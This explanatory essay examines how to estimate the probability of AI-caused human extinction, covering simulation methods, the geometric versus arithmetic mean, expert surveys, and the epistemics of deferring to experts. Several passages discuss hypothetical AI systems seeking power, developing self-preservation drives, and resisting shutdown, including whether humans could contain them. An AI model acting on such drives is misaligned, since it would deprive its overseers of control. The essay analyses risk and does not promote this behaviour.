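In both groups, the direct answer was higher than the product, as we would expect if splitting a question into steps lowers people's estimates. But the difference was modest, and the same people answered both kinds of question.

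Froolow then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. For each of the six steps, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. Repeating this 5,000 times produced 5,000 levels of risk.

About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The results tend to be low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to about 1%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is below 3%. Its headline estimate of the overall risk is 1.6%.

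Froolow doesn't think this makes AI safe. If a doctor said that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6% risk of death, Froolow would have to think very hard before agreeing.

### Why the choice of mean matters

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we turn each of the n probabilities into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is much higher, perhaps 15% according to the essay.

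To see which average gives the overall probability, suppose you board one of ten ferries at random. Nine have a 1% chance of sinking, and the tenth has a 91% chance. The arithmetic mean of these risks is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 2%. If 1,000 people each took a separate trip on a randomly chosen ferry, we would expect about 9 to sink on the safer ferries and 91 on the dangerous one. That is 100 out of 1,000, so your chance of sinking is 10%, the arithmetic mean. An insurer who used the 2% figure and charged $2 for every $100 of cover would lose an average of $8 per $100 of cover.

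Most of your risk of sinking comes from the one dangerous ferry, even though you are probably on a safe one. In the same way, the overall probability of catastrophe could be substantial even if we probably live in a low-risk world. If the 5,000 results represent worlds we might be living in, our credence in catastrophe should be the expected chance, which is the arithmetic mean of those results.

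The simulation couldn't have lowered that mean by much. When someone draws answers independently, the average of the products is close to the product of the averages, which was 18.7% before the simulation. Accounting for uncertainty spread out the results, but the drop to 1.6% came mainly from the choice of mean.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when we combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Suppose three forecasters give odds of 1:1,000, 1:100 and 1:10. The geometric mean is 1:100, which seems a fair summary. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is about 3.4% and depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. Some forecasters therefore use the geometric mean of odds by default, and Froolow defended it on similar grounds.

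The choice of mean depends on whether the 5,000 results are forecasts or possible worlds. If they are forecasts, the geometric mean may be reasonable, but then the simulation shows only that about half of the forecasts were below 3%, not that we probably live in a low-risk world. They are also odd forecasts, because each one combines answers from up to six people and may not match what any of them believes. If the results are possible worlds, we can talk about which one we live in, but we need the arithmetic mean. The essay describes the results as worlds but uses the geometric mean.

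The independent draws also ignore that someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others for the same reason, as Froolow acknowledges. In the example of the three safeguards, if we draw each one's chance of failing independently, as either 10% or 90%, half of the results are below 1% and the average, which is the overall probability, is 12.5%. If the companies are either careless about everything or careful about everything, half of the results are still below 1%, but the overall probability nearly triples to 36.5%.

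The third step also makes some worlds look safer than they are. If a respondent thought people would almost certainly order an AGI to do something catastrophic, their answer to that step would be close to zero. Any simulation that used this answer would count as low-risk, even though the answer covers only catastrophes caused by AI getting out of control.

The claim about low-risk worlds is also less robust than the general pattern. When Froolow used either the experts' answers alone or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the share of results below 3% fell to between 35% and 40%, which would make it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is above 3%. All the results depend on whether 42 people's opinions are a good guide to how AI will turn out.

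Most of these objections don't undermine Froolow's practical advice. If the risk is either very low or very high, it would be valuable to find out which, because a government might accept large economic costs in a high-risk world that would make no sense in a low-risk one. Froolow thought it would be most useful to investigate whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, since that step did most to separate the dangerous simulations from the safe ones.

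### If the model is wrong

Even a careful calculation tells us only how likely an outcome is if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes:

P(doom) = P(model right) × estimate if right + P(model wrong) × estimate if wrong

In their example, a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, you put the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives the second half of the formula, one in a million. Your estimate should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

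A flaw could be in the theory, in how someone applied it, or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need a retraction. Models of AI doom are probably much less reliable than these papers, because the theory is in doubt. It would be very optimistic to give any of the models a 99% chance of being right.

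The correction is largest for extreme estimates. For example, the strong optimist's probability of doom was 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that the four-route model or its inputs are badly wrong, and a 10% chance of doom in that case, the optimist's estimate should be about 1%, a hundred times higher. Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. This supports shminux's suspicion of extreme confidence in either direction, but it doesn't show that every estimate should be close to 50%.

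The answerer in the LessWrong exchange already made a correction of this kind by allowing about 10% for errors in the model. In the formula, this means the model is about 90% likely to be right. If doom is nearly certain under the model, the first half of the formula alone contributes almost 90% to the probability of doom.

But a 10% chance of error would reduce certainty of doom to 90% only if humanity were sure to survive whenever the model was wrong. Even if the model is wrong, AI might destroy humanity in a way the answerer had never considered. The table shows the total probability of doom for someone whose model puts it at 99%, depending on how much they trust the model and the probability they would give without it.

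| Probability that the model is right | Total if doom is 5% likely when the model is wrong | Total if doom is 50% likely when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 61% | 79% |
| 30% | 33% | 65% |

What the person would believe without the model hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row it accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 65%. The answerer's high estimate therefore depends on being about 90% confident in the model, and the field's immaturity is directly relevant to whether anyone should be. The answerer thought a 10% allowance for error was about as likely to be too large as too small. shminux could accept the rest of the answerer's reasoning and still reply that 40% or 70% would be more sensible in a field with no tested theory.

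No argument can fully correct for its own mistakes, because the correction is a further judgment that may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments, since two are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. The models of AI doom are less independent than their number suggests, because Froolow borrowed Carlsmith's structure and all of them rely on similar ideas about AI systems that seek power. Someone who doubts all these models needs another source for the second half of the formula, and the most obvious one is expert opinion.

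## Is there an expert consensus on AI extinction?

Researchers have surveyed experts several times about the probability of AI extinction, and the median answer has ranged from 2% to 25%. Some of this variation is real disagreement, but much of it arises because researchers surveyed different people and asked them different questions.

Katja Grace led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest survey, her research group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of them replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026. The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause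 "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups exchanged arguments and forecasts. A February 2026 survey covered 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk who attended the same summit and agreed to make their answers public. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026.

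The table lists these surveys newest first. Their results can't be ranked, because only the two AI Impacts surveys share a question, and the row for the later one combines that question with two similar ones.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Advanced AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050 | Highest answers 60–80%; others "low"; some gave no estimate |
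| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | A catastrophe related to AI kills more than 10% of all people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%; middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% |
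| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment; most versions have no time limit | Median 10%, mean 18%; a quarter at 1% or less, a quarter at 25% or more |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same, with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |

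Only the tournament asked about extinction alone. The summit question didn't mention AI, although most people there probably had it in mind. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be hard to cause and that, if it happened, it would mainly come from later effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

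The Forecasting Research Institute's question, unlike AI Impacts', excludes an AI takeover that kills nobody but includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves seven billion alive. A person could therefore answer 10% to AI Impacts and 2% to the institute without contradicting themselves.

Its two figures are also conditional on how fast AI progresses. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Suppose someone gives the median answer for each scenario, thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects slow progress otherwise. Their overall probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. Someone who agrees with both conditional figures but thinks rapid progress is 75% likely would reach 8%.

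### How wording changes the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts gave three versions of its extinction question to three randomly chosen groups. The first asked about AI advances in general, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about cases in which people are unable to control advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 10% for the third version and 5% for the other two. The third version can't describe a more probable event than the first, because every catastrophe caused by a loss of control is also caused by AI advances. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

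Wording made an even bigger difference to answers about when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear.

The answer format may also affect people's estimates. The researchers who ran the persuasion tournament also gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual question. Some people who write "5%" may mean a tiny probability. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because someone expressing a tiny probability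 as a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant far less.

Words like "catastrophe" cover a wide range of outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk over several rounds. They thought 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But they could count a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold at the death of about 800 million people, and its median estimate was 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress.

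Some polls don't ask for a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. We can't convert that figure into a p(doom), since one person might call a 2% chance plausible and another might use the word only for chances above 30%. Nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

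The wording can also change when people cite a survey. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, summarizes the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". His summary leaves out disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The median for extinction alone could be well below 10%.

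### Who counts as an expert?

AI Impacts treats people as experts if they have published at a leading AI venue. Anyone can check whether a person meets this criterion, but most who do study how to make AI systems work, and few have studied how a technology might wipe out humanity. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at those venues.

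People who work on AI safety have usually thought more about the question. But many of them chose the work because they already believed the danger was serious, as many theologians chose theirs because they already believed in God. A high median estimate among safety leaders is therefore partly a result of who enters the field. The same effect is visible among non-experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who expect AI to go well may be less likely to attend an event about its risks.

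SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes another selected group, twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies who gave video interviews to the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewees know the technology very well, but Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, so we can't infer from the interviews what people at these companies typically think.

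Superforecasters are experts in forecasting rather than in AI. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. These estimates don't show which group we should trust, but anyone describing "the expert view" has to choose between the groups or find a way to combine their estimates.

Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates in the Nordic poll. Whether they count as experts on AI extinction is debatable. A strict enough standard might exclude almost everyone, since nobody has experienced such an event.

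### Who answers, and Dietterich's objection

A survey of well-chosen experts can still mislead if the worried ones are more likely to reply. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others complete the survey, there will be 60 worried respondents and 70 others. About 46% of respondents will be worried, compared with 30% of all the researchers.

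The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, raised a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that by asking for the probability of extinction, AI Impacts promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. The questions might therefore influence the people who answer them, and they might also put off people who reject the premise.

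AI Impacts doesn't name Dietterich, but its reply covers both points. On whether the questions influenced the answers, it points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned. It also asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways in 2023, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

This answer is only partial, because all four questions mention extinction, so the similar medians can't show what researchers would have said without the prompt. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that used an open question, and only 3% of those who answered named existential risk as their main concern. That result is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that seems almost certain, such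 as a flood of fake videos. But it suggests that few AI researchers think much about extinction unless asked.

AI Impacts has a stronger reply to the concern that people who refused to take part skewed the results. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If questions about extinction drove many people away, more should have quit on reaching them. AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part out of worry about extinction, yet their median estimate was also 5%.

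This makes it hard to believe that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure by flooding the survey. It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who leave after looking at the questions. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey and saw some questions, about 15% left without answering any, although many had probably not reached the page that mentions extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, which is too few to settle anything, and two of them mentioned wanting to avoid the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

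Some biases run in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so nobody can be sure of the net effect of these biases.

### Field's two camps

None of this explains why two researchers who answer the same question in the same survey can give 1% and 50%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated this by asking experts about the beliefs behind their estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship program as Field.

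The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns of the table show each group's average rating.

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate the catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
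| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects it to try to preserve itself. The averages suggest that safety researchers and academics disagree less about what an AI would try to do than about whether anyone could stop it. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to expect drives for self-preservation, but much less confident that people could switch an AI off. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their averages are imprecise.

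The camps are also looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, answers to one question account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Many people must therefore hold a mixture of the two views.

Field also found that many AI experts don't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, were less likely than the rest to think we could always turn a misbehaving AI off (15% versus 41%).

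Field suggests that some skepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also go the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it and learn its vocabulary than people who consider the subject silly. The safety researchers, who are both worried and familiar with the terms, may account for part of the pattern too.

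In a small experiment within the study, respondents read one of four short, randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey. Still, there is little evidence that skeptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. The AI Impacts results also suggest that familiarity makes only a modest difference, since people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

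### Why a median is not a consensus

Any set of numbers has a median, however much they differ. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%, and another five give 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The median is 10% in both groups, but only the first group has anything like a consensus. In the second, four of the five experts think 10% is badly wrong.

The AI researchers in the 2024 survey were more like the second group. A quarter of them answered 1% or less, and a quarter 25% or more. In odds, that is 1:99 against 1:3, so everyone in the upper quarter gave odds at least 33 times as high as anyone in the lower quarter. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania concludes from these figures that the field can't agree on anything.

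The median is also less stable than it looks when many people give round numbers. It doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but only 51% of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more. If roughly 20 of the 1,489 had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3% for the same question wording. A minority of very high answers puts it well above the median in both years.

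### What most experts do agree on

Hanania goes too far, because the same quartiles show some agreement. At least three quarters of the researchers gave a probability of 1% or more, and at least three quarters gave 25% or less. If the respondents are typical, most AI researchers think disaster is neither practically impossible nor practically certain. The LessWrong answerer's "fuzzy" 90% would be far above most of their estimates, even though the AI Impacts question covers more than extinction.

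Experts agree more broadly that the danger deserves attention. In Field's study, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and Portfolio reports that 72% of the 2024 AI Impacts respondents wanted more AI safety research. In May 2023, many prominent scientists also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories can't show how common this opinion is, because it leaves out people who disagreed.

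Someone could agree with all of this and have almost any p(doom). The statement doesn't give a number, so people who put it at 1% and at 90% could both sign. In Field's study, 43% said that people overstate catastrophic risks. If nearly everyone rated both survey items, at least about a fifth of respondents must have said both this and that researchers should be concerned.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI development should go. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

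## How far should expert opinion move a rational estimate?

Expert opinion can be evidence even when experts disagree. Bayes' rule applies to an expert's opinion as it does to a laboratory's report about its AI systems. How far the opinion should move our estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the opinion would be if AI were going to cause extinction, divided by how probable it would be if AI were not.

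Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of doom, then hears ten experts say it isn't coming. Suppose also that 80% of experts would say this if humanity were safe, and 60% would still say it if doom were coming. Each denial is then 0.75 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the person's new estimate depends on whether the experts formed their views independently. The last column is for someone who starts at 90%, like the answerer on LessWrong.

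| How the ten opinions are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 0.75^10 = 0.056 | 5% | 34% |
| Three are independent, and the other seven repeat them | 0.75^3 = 0.42 | 30% | 79% |
| One is independent, and the other nine repeat it | 0.75 | 43% | 87% |
| Experts would deny doom equally often either way | 1 | 50% | 90% |

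Expert opinions are independent here if, once you know whether doom is coming, learning one expert's opinion doesn't help you predict another's. AI researchers' opinions clearly aren't independent, because they read the same papers, go to the same conferences and work with similar systems. Pessimists' opinions aren't either, since many of them learned the arguments from the same few writers.

About 15 independent denials would be needed to lower the answerer's estimate from 90% to 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Nearly 1,500 researchers answered that survey's question, but it is unclear whether their opinions together count for more or less than 15 independent ones.

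### The chorus of deniers

Yudkowsky remarked that he could in principle notice he was doomed, even though every doomed world contains many people who deny it. At the rates above, the chance that at least one of ten independent experts denies doom is 99.99% if doom is coming, and even closer to 100% if it isn't. So Yudkowsky is right that the existence of deniers is almost worthless as evidence.

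The number of deniers is another matter. An expert is twice as likely to predict doom if it is coming (40% against 20%), so each such prediction doubles the odds. Starting again from 50%, with ten independent experts:

| Experts who deny doom | Experts who predict doom | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5% |
| 9 | 1 | 13% |
| 8 | 2 | 29% |
| 7 | 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% |

If we would expect about eight out of ten experts to deny doom in a safe world and six in a doomed one, then finding that seven deny it should barely change our estimate, because that result is about equally likely in either world. To learn anything from the number of deniers, we need some idea of how many there would be in each kind of world, and we have no sample of safe and doomed worlds to estimate this from.

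Who gives the warning also matters, because someone who would warn of doom whatever happened provides no new evidence by doing it again. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. Christiano has studied the problem for years and gave fairly moderate estimates in 2023, so a change in his opinion would be informative. But he already put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% then, which many people would call a meaningful risk, so what is new may be mostly his view of the timing.

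Carlsmith also argues that it makes sense to become more worried when experts unexpectedly sign letters or quit their jobs, but that someone who can already predict more of them will do so next year should be more worried now. Bayes' rule limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Someone whose credence in doom is 1% should think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, because a 10% chance of having a 10% credence already accounts for the whole 1%.

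The deniers' reasons can count for more than their number, but only for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones. If humanity were safe, we might expect some deniers to have a good explanation of why, so it would be worrying if they had only bad arguments. The same applies to people predicting doom, since they probably exist in every safe world too.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a large group comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no question on which people vote independently and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If the chance is below 50%, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

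| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

In the chorus example, experts are right 80% of the time in a safe world but only 40% of the time in a doomed one. The majority of a large enough group would therefore almost always deny doom, even when it was coming, so its verdict would be useless as a warning. The size of the majority would still be informative. With 1,000 independent experts, about 800 denials would point strongly to safety, while about 600 would point strongly to doom.

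The theorem gives only weak support to the consensus-based view. We don't know that AI researchers are better than a coin toss at predicting doom, and their judgments aren't independent. Most of them also give a probability rather than a yes or no.

### Why not trust your own judgment?

A stronger argument for deference is that your own opinion is also just one person's. Gregory Lewis argued in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that people should usually give very little weight to which view they find most persuasive, and should follow an idealized consensus of experts instead. If a stranger with your education and abilities disagreed with most experts, you would probably bet on the experts, and it is hard to see why you should bet differently when you are the one who disagrees.

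Gregory Lewis distinguishes how likely something seems on your own judgment from how likely you believe it is all things considered. A researcher might judge doom 60% likely on their own, but 15% likely after taking other people's opinions into account. Reporting both numbers is useful because if everyone in a group reports only the second, they can end up repeating a single opinion many times.

shminux appealed to a similar idea, Scott Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander described reading books that proposed radical revisions of ancient history. Each seemed convincing, and so did the rebuttals, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in this subject his feeling of being convinced was no guide to the truth. In terms of Bayes' rule, if false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is then reasonable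 to ignore clever arguments and believe what professional historians believe.

This explains why a person might hear a persuasive case for 95% and not change their estimate. But Alexander could rely on a consensus of historians. Hanania thinks people can generally trust an expert consensus where one exists, but that there isn't one on AI extinction. Someone who stops judging the arguments about AI still has to choose which experts to trust, and may need to judge the arguments to do so.

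Modesty also can't be a rule for everyone, because if no one thought about AI extinction for themselves, there would be no expert opinion to defer to. Alexander acknowledged this and was glad that some people never develop learned helplessness.

### Peers who disagree

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) considers how much weight to give an adviser. If you defer to her judgment completely, you treat her as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she also had any evidence that only you have. If you think she is as good a judge as you are, she is your epistemic peer, and on the equal weight view you should give her conclusions the same weight as your own.

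Imagine two engineers with equally good records who separately calculate how much weight a bridge can hold. One gets 40 tons and the other 50. Before they started, each would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to have made the mistake. On the equal weight view, each should still think this after seeing the answers. Otherwise, an engineer could assume that her colleague was probably wrong each time they disagreed. Eventually she could conclude that she was the better engineer without ever checking who was right, which Elga calls absurd.

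The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. If one engineer calculated correctly, her calculation is a good reason to believe her answer, and it seems odd that a colleague's mistake should cancel half of that reason. But neither engineer can tell from the disagreement alone who made the mistake, so both have a reason to check their work.

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgment about almost everything interesting, even though smart friends disagree about so much. People who disagree about a controversial question usually disagree about many related ones too, so neither had good reason to regard the other as a peer on that subject. Among AI experts, for example, a pessimist who thinks skeptics are wrong about whether AI systems will have goals, and about whether people can switch them off, needn't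 expect them to be right half the time about extinction. But the skeptics can say the same about the pessimist, so each camp can dismiss the other without learning anything.

Something like this may have happened in the 2022 tournament. Its organizers hoped that debate would make the experts' and superforecasters' views converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't.

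Even people who accept each other as peers may not know how to give their estimates equal weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people tried to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Averaging the two probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds both weight the groups equally, but the first gives about 10% and the second corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

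Ordinary averaging also fits badly with Bayes' rule. Suppose both groups accept a new finding that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. Averaging their estimates and then applying the finding gives 36%, while applying the finding to each estimate and then averaging gives 28%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 8% in either order, but that alone doesn't make it the right way to weigh the groups. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, conclude that the most obvious Bayesian versions of the view are untenable, and say that the tenable ones they propose are not necessarily desirable.

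### When experts have reasons to be wrong

Yudkowsky attacked modesty at length in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks whether to trust experts depends on their incentives. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting it. By contrast, he argued that outsiders could see that the Bank of Japan had long kept money too tight, because the mistake didn't personally hurt the officials in charge and critics couldn't profit by pointing it out.

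By this test, it looks like most experts could be wrong about AI extinction for years. Nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and many AI researchers earn their living by making the technology more powerful. But people at AI safety organizations have incentives too, since their funding and reputation depend partly on others taking the danger seriously.

More importantly, bad incentives are only a reason to give the experts less weight. If incentives alone determine what experts say, their opinions should not change our estimate at all (the last row of the first table). A person who started at 50% should stay there, and would need other evidence for doom to reach 90%.

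### Choosing whom to trust

Laypeople have a further problem, which Alvin Goldman examined in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). How can someone who doesn't understand a subject choose between two experts who contradict each other? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could use:

| Evidence | What a newcomer to AI extinction would find |
|---|---|
| How well each expert argues and answers objections | Plenty of debates, though a good debater can be wrong |
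| How many other experts agree | Wide disagreement, with many opinions from shared sources |
| Credentials and the judgment of other experts | Eminent researchers on both sides |
| Interests and biases | Some on both sides |
| Track records | None on extinction, some on shorter-term questions |

Goldman gives a Bayesian reason for caution about counting how many people share an opinion. Followers who would believe whatever a guru said add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are.

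Credentials don't help much in choosing between experts either. Field notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while Yann LeCun believes the probability of this is effectively zero. The three shared a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

Track records are often the most useful evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't predict an eclipse, but they can check whether one happens when an astronomer said it would. People have tried to judge AI pessimists in a similar way. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* accepts that people who know little about AI can reasonably defer to others, but examines how much they should defer to Yudkowsky. It partly concerns "fast take-offs", in which AI quickly goes from modest to overwhelming abilities. The author later clarified that it would have been unreasonable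 in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that a fast take-off would happen, because the arguments still had significant gaps. This criticism concerns how people reasoned then and doesn't show that the prediction was false.

### Information and judgment

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes experts worth trusting because they have more information than you (database-experts) from those who are better at judging what information supports (analyst-experts). If someone knows everything you know and more, and reasons well, you can adopt their credence. With an analyst-expert, you should ask what they would think if they had your evidence, much as Elga recommends for gurus.

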